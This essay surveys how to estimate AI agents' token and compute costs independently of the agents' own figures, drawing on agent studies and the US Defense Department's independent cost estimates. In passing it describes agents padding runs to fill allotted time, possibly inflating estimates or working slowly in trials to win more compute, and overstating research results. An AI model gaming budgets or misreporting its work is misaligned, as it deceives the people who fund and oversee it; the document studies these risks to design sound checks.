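Even a statistical model with every relevant feature couldn't predict a single run exactly, because token use changes when an agent repeats a task. Bai and colleagues found that runs differed twofold on average and thirtyfold at the extreme. To get the average, they divided the cost of the most expensive of four runs by the cost of the cheapest for each AI model and task, then averaged over the 500 tasks. The thirtyfold difference is the largest in the whole experiment, and it is unclear from their wording whether the same AI model produced both runs.

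A ratio of 2 also makes ordinary runs look more erratic than they are, because it compares the highest and lowest of four runs. If a task's runs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), an average ratio of 2 implies that about two thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.4 of the task's median. With a median of 2 million tokens, most runs would use between 1.4 and 2.8 million.

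Under that distribution, a thirtyfold gap would almost never occur, so some tasks must be far less predictable than the rest. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that expensive tasks varied more between runs. An estimator who allowed for a thirtyfold spread on every task would flag almost no requests, but allowing for only a twofold spread would cause false alarms on the less predictable tasks.

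### Asking the agent

The agent is a reasonable candidate for estimating its own costs. It can inspect the code, it has the tools it will use for the task, and nobody has to collect data or train another model. Bai and colleagues argue that a separate predictor would have to reconstruct all of this.

They tested the idea by giving the same agents the same 500 tasks and telling them to return an estimate instead of a repair. The agents could read files and run existing tests. The prompt required a figure for each phase of the work and included a worked example. Each model made three estimates per task.

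The highest correlation between estimated and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Input tokens account for most of the cost and were harder to predict than output tokens for every model except Kimi-K2, whose correlation for input was 0.38. By Kahneman and Tversky's rule, a correlation of 0.39 narrows the likely range of token use for a single task by only about 8%.

Every model's estimates were also too low, especially for input tokens. They stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions of tokens, probably because the agents counted the files they would have to read but not how often later calls would reread them. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fell even further below actual use when Bai and colleagues removed the worked example, whose estimate of 1.27 million tokens the agents might have copied too closely. The correlations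 for these two models also dropped, to between 0.12 and 0.21. Without the example, most of the other models no longer reliably followed the instruction to estimate.

Asking an agent to estimate its own costs can also be expensive. The estimate cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, about a third as much for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2. The two models with the most expensive estimates didn't produce the best ones.

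Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models, most of them newer, to estimate the remaining cost as a range instead of a single number, and asked again at every step of the run. The tasks were software repairs, search questions, a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the agents guessed too low more often than too high. On software repairs that succeeded, the ranges contained the actual remaining cost between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 Instant had the highest rate but solved fewer of the tasks than three of the other four models, so being good at a task doesn't necessarily make an agent good at estimating its cost.

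In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' predictions with a simple rule that multiplies the average spending per turn so far by the number of turns left. The agents were usually better than the rule at predicting how much storage space they would use, but the rule often did as well as the agents at predicting money.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long tasks would take them, and most of their predictions were too high, whereas agents' token estimates were too low. These models are newer than the ones in the token experiments, so the difference may come from the models or from estimating time instead of tokens. Either way, applying an uplift fitted to token estimates could make a time estimate worse. Older models could greatly underestimate time even after a task had run. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*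 (2026), GPT-4o estimated that tasks that had run for ten minutes had taken 30 seconds.

Some agents also adjust their running time to match the time they are given. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of that period. In 14 of 158 reviewed runs, GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish the task and then slept. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, running only 1.9 times longer when asked to work 16 times as long. An estimator who uses past running times therefore needs to know whether the agent was told how long to work.

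### How TokenCast builds a forecast

TokenCast, the system that Ouyang and colleagues built, doesn't ask the agent for an estimate. It divides a run into segments, each made up of one or more consecutive calls to the language model, and describes a segment with three numbers. The first, n, is the number of calls. The second, g, is how much longer the input is at the end of the segment than at the start. The third, b, is what remains after subtracting the cost of reading the starting input once per call. If a segment starts with an input of L tokens and uses C tokens in total, then

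b = C − nL

Take an invented run in which an agent explores some code for four calls and then spends five calls on the fix:

| Segment | Calls (n) | Starting input (L) | Growth (g) | Tokens used (C) | Remainder (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Fix | 5 | 16,000 | 5,000 | 92,000 | 12,000 |
| Both | 9 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 142,000 | 52,000 |

To join two segments, TokenCast adds their calls and their growth. The remainders need an extra term, because all five calls in the fix reread the 6,000 tokens that the exploration left behind:

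b = 10,000 + 12,000 + 5 × 6,000 = 52,000

Nine readings of the original 10,000 tokens plus this remainder come to 142,000, which is what the two segments used between them.

The rule lets the forecaster predict the parts separately and still account for how they affect each other.

A real run shows how much rereading can add to token use. Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document, and its first call read 129,714 tokens. It produced its answer in that call but couldn't save it because a file of the same name already existed. Fixing this brought the total to six calls. Each call read the original input, which accounted for 778,284 of the 787,465 tokens used. TokenCast had forecast 526,000 tokens before the run started and raised its forecast to 835,000 after the failed save.

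Ouyang and colleagues fit the forecasts with LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Before the run, the inputs include the words of the task description. After each call, TokenCast adds data from the run so far, such as the length of the last input, test results, and the number of calls since the agent last made progress.

One fitted model predicts the remaining cost directly. Others predict the three numbers for the next segment and for the rest of the run, and the joining rule turns these into a second forecast. A final model compares the two forecasts and corrects the result. On repairs by GPT-5.4, the direct forecast was more accurate before the run started, but the segment forecast was better once some calls had finished, because TokenCast could then use measured context growth.

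For a 90% prediction interval, two more models predict the 5th and 95th percentiles. Ouyang and colleagues then test these ranges on tasks kept out of the training data and measure how far actual token use falls outside them. If, for instance, it falls outside by no more than 40,000 tokens on nine out of ten tasks, they extend the range by 40,000 tokens at both ends.

TokenCast first forecast that one repair by GPT-5.4 would use 195,000 tokens, with an interval of 105,000 to 334,000. After the 14th call, the agent couldn't reproduce the bug because of an incompatibility with another library, and the forecast rose to 282,000. The agent found a workaround on the next call, and the forecast fell to 252,000. The run used 243,000 tokens in the end. Computing all the forecasts for a typical repair takes about 33 milliseconds and uses no language model.

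### Accuracy before and during a run

Ouyang and colleagues recorded 11,712 runs of 240 tasks, using six models and two harnesses. The tasks were software repairs, search questions, exam questions and questions about long documents. The researchers kept all runs of a task together when dividing the data, so TokenCast never forecast a task it had trained on.

GPT-5.4 used an average of 476,000 tokens per software repair. Before the work started, TokenCast's forecasts were off by an average of 144,000 tokens and the agent's own estimates by 152,000. A very basic reference-class forecast, which used the median of past runs for every task, was off by 179,000. TokenCast reduced that error by about 20%, and the agent's own estimates reduced it by about 15%. The table gives the average error on software repairs for all six models, in thousands of tokens. For forecasts made during the run, it gives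 the error in predicting the number of tokens still to be used.

| Model | Before: past median | Before: self-estimate | Before: TokenCast | During: past median | During: self-estimate | During: TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |
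| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 173 | 124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 | 218 | 214 | 152 |

Four kinds of task and six models give 24 comparisons of estimates made before the task started. TokenCast had the smaller error in 11 of them and the self-estimate in 13, and their errors differed by about 1% on average. Ouyang and colleagues also compared TokenCast with whichever of four rival methods did best in each case. TokenCast was on average 2.2% worse than the best rival before the start and 27.8% better once calls had finished.

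The agents could see the same record of the run when they revised their estimates, but they used it poorly. On software repairs, their revised estimates were only 2% to 13% more accurate than the past median, while TokenCast's were 30% to 54% more accurate. Lin and colleagues likewise found that agents changed their estimates during a run, but that the changes did not reliably make the estimates more accurate.

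The comparison favours TokenCast in one respect, because Ouyang and colleagues fitted it to past tasks but used the agents' own estimates without adjustment. If those estimates were raised to correct for their usual shortfall, the ones made before a task starts might be more accurate than TokenCast's.

On tasks that the agents repeated many times, TokenCast's 90% intervals from before the run contained the actual cost 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges. TokenCast's intervals were more than twice as wide (752,500 tokens compared with 354,300), so the main fault in the agents' ranges was that they were too narrow. TokenCast's intervals still missed the actual cost 18% of the time instead of the intended 10%, so a check that questioned every cost outside them would raise nearly twice as many queries as planned. During the run, coverage rose to 91.2% for TokenCast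 and 77.0% for the agents.

### New kinds of task and new models

The TokenCast results so far come from new tasks similar to those it was trained on. To test it on other kinds of work, Ouyang and colleagues used LiveClawBench, a separate collection of agent runs from ten areas of work. They trained TokenCast on nine areas and tested it on the tenth. Its error in predicting the remaining cost was 47% larger than the error in the agents' own estimates, but 15% smaller after they added 20 tasks from the tenth area to the training data. For single calls, its error was 31% larger before the tasks were added and 18% smaller afterwards.

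On a new kind of task, an agent's own estimate may therefore be the better guide until the estimator has some data from finished tasks or trial runs. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how well TokenCast predicts the total cost before a task in a new area starts, which someone checking a request would most want to know.

Switching to a new model also removes most of the benefit. With no data on the new model, TokenCast's error for single calls was 2% larger than the error from using that model's past median as the forecast. With data from 20 tasks, it was 5% smaller. Changing the harness had a similar effect. When Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast on one harness and tested it on another, its forecasts before a task started were 4% worse than the second harness's past median. They were 17% better than that median when TokenCast was trained on the second harness.

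Other changes reduced accuracy less. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the software repairs by length, trained TokenCast on the shortest four fifths and tested it on the longest fifth. Its predictions made before a run started had an error 7.8% larger than with a random split, but still 12.4% smaller than that of the agent's own estimates. They also turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which cut the median run from 273,000 tokens to 238,000. Without retraining, TokenCast predicted the remaining cost as well as a version trained with reasoning off.

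### Stopping runs that will exceed the budget

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether better forecasts during a run would save money. They replayed 288 recorded repairs by GPT-5.4 under seven budgets, from 174,000 to 604,000 tokens. A plain limit stops a run once it has used the whole budget. With TokenCast, a controller stops the run as soon as the tokens used so far plus the forecast of tokens still needed exceed the budget.

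With a budget of 234,000 tokens, half of the runs finished under the plain limit and half finished with TokenCast. The average run used 191,000 tokens under the plain limit and 141,000 with TokenCast, because TokenCast's controller stopped runs earlier if they were going to hit the limit anyway. The average saving across the seven budgets was 21.3%. It was 34.6% for the smallest budget, where most runs were bound to fail, and 7.8% for the largest.

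Using the agent's own estimates for the same purpose gave worse results. Averaged over the budgets, 44% of runs finished, compared with 60% for TokenCast. Asking the agent again after each call used 166,000 tokens per run, more than the repair work itself used.

This test counted a run as complete if it reached the point where the recorded run had ended, whether or not the agent had fixed the bug. GPT-5.4 fixed only about four in ten bugs. The agents didn't know about any budget, and an agent that did might work differently. Still, the replay suggests that someone who releases a budget in stages could use such forecasts to decide whether to pay for the next stage.

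### Agents with nothing to gain

No agent's budget depended on its estimate in these experiments. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for a median estimate and told them not to add unexplained safety margins. The results show how well agents can predict their costs, but not what they would report if a higher estimate got them more compute.

This makes TokenCast's near tie with self-estimates more useful. On familiar kinds of task, an estimator can ignore the agent's figure and lose almost no accuracy, which prevents the agent from raising the estimate by inflating its own prediction. The self-estimate is most valuable on unfamiliar kinds of task, but there the estimator has the least data for judging whether the agent reported it honestly.

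However, TokenCast isn't fully separate from the agent during a run, because one of its most important inputs at that stage is the number of unfinished items on a to-do list the agent writes.

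## Estimating a task unlike any on record

Reference classes and statistical models are both based on finished tasks, so their accuracy on a new one depends on what is new about it. The agent that repairs bugs in a software library might next be given another bug, where only the content is new. It might be asked to translate the whole library into another programming language, which is a new kind of task. It might do an ordinary repair while running on a newly released model. Or a user might ask it for an algorithm that makes the library ten times faster, when nobody knows whether one exists.

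An estimator can judge the cost of fixing another bug from the range of past repairs, but it has no such range for the translation. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, TokenCast did worse than the agents' own estimates in a new area of work until it had data from 20 tasks there. When the tasks are familiar but the model is new, the estimator can find out how much the model uses by having it repeat some old tasks. The faster algorithm is harder to estimate because it may not be achievable on any budget.

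### One cheap run of the whole task

When few similar tasks are on record, the estimator can pay for a trial run. Jakub Smékal of Stanford University measured how much this helps in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, using five bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Smékal prepared twelve descriptions of each bug, and the model Kimi K3 worked from each description 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

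The fullest description had eight sections, including a user story (a short account of what a user needs), example cases that the repaired code must handle, and a list of requirements. Nine others left out parts of this. Of the remaining two, one was the raw output of the failing tests and the other contained the fix itself. Smékal dropped the latter from the analysis because real users rarely know the solution in advance. That left eleven descriptions at three levels of effort, or 33 settings for each task.

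The predictor splits the cost of a run into a level for the task and an effect for the setting. It uses logarithms, so the effects multiply. Let y(t, b, e) be the average log cost of task t with description b at effort e, and ȳ(t) the task's average over all settings. The predictor learns the effect of each setting from four tasks:

s(b, e) = average over the four tasks of [y(t, b, e) − ȳ(t)]

To price the fifth task, the estimator runs it k times in one cheap setting, with description b₀ at effort e₀, and records the log costs z₁ to z_k. Then

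level = average of z₁ to z_k − s(b₀, e₀)

predicted log cost = level + s(b, e)

Suppose that on earlier tasks, runs with the full description at low effort cost 0.4 times the task's typical price, and runs with the least detailed description at maximum effort cost twice the typical price. If a trial run of a new task with the full description at low effort costs $0.12, the new task's typical price is $0.12/0.4, or $0.30. A run with the least detailed description at maximum effort should then cost about $0.60.

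Smékal held out each task in turn and predicted its other 32 settings, 160 in all:

| Trial runs | Cost of trial runs | Median error | Settings predicted within 50% | Multiplier that covers 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | 25% | not given |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% | 1.9 |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% | 1.8 |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% | 1.7 |

With one trial run, the prediction of $0.60 would become a budget of $1.14. That budget covers the average cost of a setting but doesn't allow for single runs varying around the average. When the same setting was repeated, about two thirds of runs typically cost within a factor of 1.34 of the median. If all these errors are lognormal, the prediction would have to be multiplied by about 2.1 to cover 90% of single runs.

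The 161% figure overstates how inaccurate estimates without a trial run have to be. Without a trial run, the formula sets the level to zero in log dollars, which amounts to guessing that every task typically costs $1. The five tasks had median costs between $0.11 and $1.16. If the estimator instead uses the geometric mean of the other four tasks' median costs as its guess for each task, the typical error is about 75%. One trial run still cuts that error roughly in half.

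Paying for more trial runs adds little. Ten runs average out most of the random variation, but the error only falls to 25%, because the prediction relies on a change of description having the same effect on every task, and the effect varies. Cutting the full description down to the user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average, but by 13% to 24% on four of the tasks and 115% on the fifth. With only five tasks, even the average is uncertain, and Smékal gives a 90% interval of 5% to 59%.

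A shorter description doesn't always make a task cost more. Leaving out any one of five sections, including the requirements and the success criteria, made no measurable difference. Leaving out the example cases led to about 7% more calls to the model. The raw test output has almost no structure, but tasks cost the least with it on four of the five tasks at low effort, perhaps because it shows exactly which cases fail. The effort setting mattered much more than the description. Going from low to maximum effort multiplied a task's cost by 3.6 to 6.5, so an estimator who doesn't know the setting can be far off even with a good description.

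Smékal also compares the predictor with the agents that Bai and colleagues asked for self-estimates. The agents' best correlation with actual use was 0.39, while the predictor's correlation was 0.08 without a trial run and 0.72 with one. The comparison is loose because the predictor's five tasks had costs that differ tenfold, which makes them easy to tell apart once each has run, while Bai's agents had to estimate 500 tasks without running any.

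All five tasks are Python repairs from one benchmark. Kimi K3 solved four of them at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86% of the time. The study therefore covers new content in a known kind of task, and provides little evidence about new kinds of work or jobs that often fail. The trial run is also a complete attempt at the task, so at these success rates it will usually fix the bug and make the rest of the budget unnecessary. The method makes most sense for jobs that recur, or when an agent wants money for a more expensive setting than the one the estimator tried.

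### Trying part of a long job

If a job is too long to run twice, the estimator can try part of it. Say the library to be translated has 200 files. The estimator picks ten at random, has the agent translate them, and finds that each takes 300,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 300,000. The forecast for the whole library is 60 million tokens, but with only ten files sampled, the 90% interval runs from about 25 to 95 million. The forecast also leaves out the work of getting the translated files to run together, which only starts once they all exist.

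Picking the files at random matters because the files an agent would start with may be the easiest. The agent may also behave differently in a trial, for instance by working slowly to inflate the estimate for the full job.

Many jobs don't divide into files, and scaling up the early part of a single run gives too low an estimate because the context grows with each call. With the earlier figures of 5,000 starting tokens and 1,500 more per call, ten calls read 117,500 tokens. Four times that is 470,000, but a run of 40 calls reads 1.37 million. The estimator can avoid this mistake by putting the starting length and growth from the trial into the formula. It still has to guess the number of calls, and ten calls of exploring a codebase may give little idea of how many the fix will need.

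### Forecasting a large training run from small ones

Agents that do machine-learning research may ask for compute to train a model. An estimator can quickly check the compute for one planned run, because it follows from the size of the model and the amount of data. It is harder to predict whether the trained model will be good enough. Researchers estimate this by training small models first and extending the trend to larger ones.

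The trend is in the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data, so lower is better. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a standard form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

C is the compute, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. A and α determine how far above the floor the model starts and how fast the gap closes. Researchers fit all three to the small runs. If the agent wants to reach a target loss T, the compute it needs is

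C = (A / (T − L∞))^(1/α)

Suppose three small runs, with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, reach losses of 3.00, 2.79 and 2.63. A curve with a floor of 2.0 fits them well, and so does one with a floor of 2.2, which passes within 0.01 of all three points.

| Target loss | Compute needed with a floor of 2.0 | Compute needed with a floor of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1,024 | 1,480 |
| 2.3 | 169,000 | 5.3 million |

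For the target about ten times beyond the largest small run, the second forecast is 45% higher than the first. For the lower target of 2.3, it is 31 times higher. No amount of compute will reach that lower target if the real floor is above 2.3.

Real training runs show the same pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted separate curves to different samples of 128 small runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther from it, mostly because the fitted floor differed from sample to sample. Extending a curve over one order of magnitude had worked well.

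Some forecasts stay accurate much further beyond the data they were fitted to. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of model size and compute for a particle-physics model, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. All five came within 1% of the predicted loss. Accuracy also depends on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the runs that used the most compute in a collection from those that used less, with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error from the widely used Chinchilla formula.

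A 1% error in loss can mean a large error in compute. In the invented example, if the real curve lies 1% higher than the fitted one at the target loss of 2.5, the agent needs about 1,710 units instead of 1,024. An estimator who gives a range for the loss therefore has to convert it into a range for compute before comparing it with a request.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists things that can break a scaling law, such as test data leaking into the training data, a change in the data, or a qualitative change in how the model behaves. It recommends leaving out some runs, predicting them from the others, and checking whether the errors look random. If the errors drift in one direction, the curve is probably wrong and its predictions will get worse the further it is extended.

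Even a good scaling law covers only part of what an agent may request. It forecasts the loss of one well-run training job, but the agent may need dozens of runs to find settings that work, and the user may care about something other than loss. Most other jobs don't come in small versions that resemble the large one. For example, fixing a typo is too different from redesigning a database to help estimate its cost.

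### Asking how long a person would take

The estimator may have no record of agents doing a new kind of task but some idea of how long it takes people. An estimate of human time is also useful in itself if the request includes time for people to check the work.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared forecasts with tracked working times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The developers' own estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with actual time on a logarithmic scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.46, although it was given only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code. The rank correlations were closer, at 0.50 for the developers and 0.44 for Claude. By Kahneman and Tversky's rule, the developers' estimates narrow the likely range for a task by about 26%, and Claude's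 by about 11%.

Giving Claude ten finished tasks with their actual times barely helped. The logarithmic correlation rose to 0.48, but the rank correlation fell to 0.39. An estimator also cannot check such a forecast by rewording the prompt and asking again. On a separate set of conversations, Claude's answers to differently worded prompts had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with each other, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

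Claude's estimates were also too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Keeping estimates close to the average is sensible up to a point, but it means an honest request for an unusually long task will look too high in a budget check.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found the same bunching towards the middle when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro estimated human times for SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, the two models put the tasks in roughly the right order but overestimated the times. Liu and colleagues got better results by inferring a task's difficulty from which models had solved it. In their formula, the chance that a model succeeds is

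P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human time. On Cybench, 92.3% of the resulting estimates were between half and twice the actual time.

This way of scoring difficulty works only if many models have already tried the task. An estimator could have several cheap models try it first, but if none of them solves it, the task has no usable difficulty score. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of the Cybench test.

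Human time is also a poor guide to agent cost. On SWE-bench Verified, the expert ratings of repair times were only weakly related to how many tokens agents used. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Pay may be no better a guide. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that on one set of paid software jobs, the price of a job was unrelated to whether a model could do it.

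Language models seem to confuse the time they need for a task with the time a person would need. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, because it gave estimates suited to a person for tasks it finished in seconds. When the task labelled harder was the faster of a pair, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower one in only 2 of 11 cases.

### What unfinished attempts hide

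A run that fails or hits a limit shows only that success would have taken more resources than the run used. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If the estimator leaves these runs out, the record will understate the resources needed to succeed.

Suppose an agent attempts ten similar repairs with a limit of 5 million tokens. Six succeed, using 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 million, and four hit the limit. An estimator who sets the budget at the 80th percentile of the successful repairs alone will allow 3 million tokens, which was enough for only five of the ten.

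The averages mislead in the same way. The successes used 2.33 million tokens each. Counting the stopped runs at 5 million brings the average up to 3.4 million, which is still too low. If a run is equally likely to succeed at every point, however much it has already used, the best estimate of the average is

total tokens used / number of successes = 34 million / 6 = 5.67 million

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, can handle records like this without assuming a constant chance of success. It treats a run stopped at 5 million tokens as one that needs more than 5 million. But it usually assumes that the stopped runs would have gone on like other runs that got that far. If the agent was completely stuck on those four bugs, all these figures are too low.

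Limits can also distort comparisons. Smékal first stopped each run after 60 calls to the model and found that this cut off runs with thin descriptions more often, since they take more calls. The thin descriptions would have appeared to need fewer calls than they do. Smékal repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120 calls, and 108 succeeded.

METR's measurements of human time show how large the effect can be. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks it gives to AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but acknowledges that counting them as lower bounds would increase its estimates of task length. A model's time horizon is the length, in human time, of the tasks it completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,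 2026) reanalysed the data and found that taking failed human attempts into account raised these horizons by 28% to 47%.

Another bias has the opposite effect. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's human times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the people METR hires don't know the surrounding project. The choice of average also matters, because someone funding many tasks needs the ordinary mean, which would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

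Data are scarcest for the longest tasks, which are the most likely to lead to large requests. METR's January 2026 update included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

TokenCast's forecasts don't have this fault, because Ouyang and colleagues count tokens until a run finishes, fails or reaches a limit. But this means the forecasts predict how many tokens an attempt will use, not how many are needed to succeed.

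### When nobody knows whether success is possible

Some tasks have no known solution, so the estimator can't tell whether a long run of failures means that success is expensive or impossible. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. The experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

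An estimator could have priced those GPU-hours almost exactly, but the price would not have helped in judging whether they would be enough. The published method showed that the goal was reachable, which an estimator usually doesn't know about a research project. More compute might not have helped either, since both models spent some of theirs rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Even GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the published method in training, scored below it.

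The models' write-ups also overstated the results. An estimator that copied such results into its record without checking them would wrongly list the task as a success that took 3,000 GPU-hours.

The cost of a success is also hard to estimate when an agent succeeds only occasionally. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 tried five research tasks three times each, with up to 24 hours on one GPU per run. It beat the existing baseline in one run out of 15, and that run also beat the human researchers' solution. At that rate, a success takes 15 runs on average. But even if all five tasks are equally hard, one success in 15 is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, so the average could be as low as 3 runs or as high as 600.

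A record of failed research will go out of date because newer models will have different success rates. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that research can be much less clear-cut. Results on easily verified tasks may therefore be a poor reference class for other research tasks.

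An estimator can still estimate the cost of an attempt, or of one stage of it. In *ResearchGym*, the agent's progress levelled off after about nine hours. A budget holder who knew that could pay for nine hours and ask for new evidence before paying for the other 15.

### When to give a wide range or none

The number of comparable tasks puts a limit on how narrow an honest range can be. If n past tasks and the new one all come from the same distribution, the chance that the new one falls between the cheapest and the most expensive of the past ones is

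(n − 1) / (n + 1)

The cost of a new task has a 50% chance of falling within the range of three past tasks of the same kind. The chance rises to 80% with nine past tasks and 90% with 19. An estimator that presents the range of three comparable tasks as a 90% interval is overstating what it knows, and if the new task is of a different kind, even 50% is too optimistic. To give a narrower range, it has to assume something about the shape of the distribution or get more information from a trial run.

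The range should also widen when reasonable methods disagree. The earlier budgets, based on past repairs and on past jobs in the same library, were 4.2 million and 13 million tokens. An estimator with no good reason to prefer one should report a range that includes both.

A range can be too wide to be useful as a check. If the estimator thinks a translation could take anything from 1 to 100 million tokens, requests for 9 million and 90 million both fall inside the range. The budget holder may take the estimate as support for either request, even though the estimator has found out almost nothing. It would be better to report that there is no basis for an estimate.

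The estimator should also not extend a scaling law far beyond the small runs unless the same method has already predicted larger runs that it wasn't fitted to. If no comparable attempt has succeeded, the estimator can set a lower bound on the resources needed for success but no upper bound. After 15 independent failures, for example, the success rate is probably below about 20%, so a success would take at least five attempts on average and may be impossible.

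## What makes an estimator independent

A budget holder can use past tasks, statistical models or trial runs to get a second figure to compare with an agent's request. The comparison is only informative if the agent can't influence the second figure and the estimator doesn't repeat the agent's mistakes. The US Department of Defense has worked on this problem since the early 1970s. A weapons programme's staff, like an agent, usually know more about the job than the people who check their figures.

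### From a review group to a legal requirement

In 1972 the Pentagon created the Cost Analysis Improvement Group to review the estimates that the Army, Navy and Air Force made for their own weapons. Congress made independent estimates a legal requirement for major programmes in 1983. In 2009 it set up the office that does the work today, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), CAPE had 157 staff and a budget of $67.9 million in fiscal year 2023. The president appoints its director, subject to Senate approval.

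The current rule is section 3222 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Independent cost estimate required before approval*. The official who decides whether a major programme may go ahead may not approve full engineering development, or production, until CAPE's director has "conducted or approved" an independent estimate and the official has considered it. The estimate must cover the weapon's whole life, including operation, support and trained staff, whoever pays for them. It must also look at alternatives that might cost less.

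Section 3222 names the office responsible for the estimate but doesn't define "independent". An earlier version of the law defined an independent estimate as one from an office that the service or agency buying the weapon did not supervise, direct or control. GAO uses a similar test, that the estimator must be outside the programme's chain of command. The current wording leaves a gap because it lets the director approve an estimate that somebody else prepared, and reviewing another office's figure is less independent than working one out from scratch.

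In December 2024, Congress narrowed the requirement in the U.S. Code through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which dropped the independent estimate before the earlier phase in which a programme matures its technology and reduces risk. That estimate had been required to identify what would drive the cost and how sensitive the total was to each driver. Early estimates are the least reliable, so a check at that stage has the most errors to catch, but the independent estimator also has the least information.

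The act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, reduced the number of programmes covered by section 3222 of the U.S. Code without changing the section's wording. The earlier version of the Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* classed a programme as major if the Secretary of Defense expected it to need more than $300 million for research and development, in 1990 dollars. The figure is now $1 billion in 2024 dollars. Prices slightly more than doubled between 1990 and 2024, so the threshold rose by roughly half in real terms. A programme can also qualify through its procurement cost or because the secretary designates it.

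With this kind of threshold, a forecast that is too low can exempt a programme from the check meant to catch low forecasts. A rule that sends only large requests from agents to an estimator would have the same problem if it used the agent's own figure to judge the request's size.

In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have abolished CAPE and repealed the requirement for independent estimates, but the final act left it out. A December 2024 bill from Senator Wicker's office apparently also proposed repealing section 3222.

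### How the two estimates meet

The programme office first writes the task description, which sets out the weapon's purpose, configuration and performance. The military service then makes its own estimate, and CAPE makes or approves the independent one. The U.S. Code's *Independent Cost Estimation and Cost Analysis* allows CAPE's director to join the discussion of any discrepancy, criticise the service's methods, and concur in the choice of estimate.

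The deciding official must consider the independent figure but can adopt a different one. The Defense Acquisition University's guidance *Cost Estimation/Affordability* says that the department's policy is to budget to CAPE's figure unless the official specifically approves an alternative. A budget holder could handle agents' requests the same way, with the independent estimate as the default and a named person responsible for any departure from it.

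The law also bars officials from using these estimates to negotiate contracts. For negotiations, they set separate targets based on how well they expect the contractor to perform. If the target is lower than the budget, the programme can keep the difference to cover later cost increases, reduce risk or buy more units. DAU warns programme managers not to let the independent estimate become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and tells them to look for ways to spend less than it predicts.

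Agents can also make an estimate self-fulfilling. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave GPT-6 Astra a set time to work, it usually ran for almost exactly that long. If an agent treats its token budget in the same way, an estimate of 5 million tokens will lead it to use about 5 million, even when 2 million would have been enough. The estimator will then look accurate on the record. A budget holder can reduce this risk by not telling the agent the estimate and by releasing the budget in parts.

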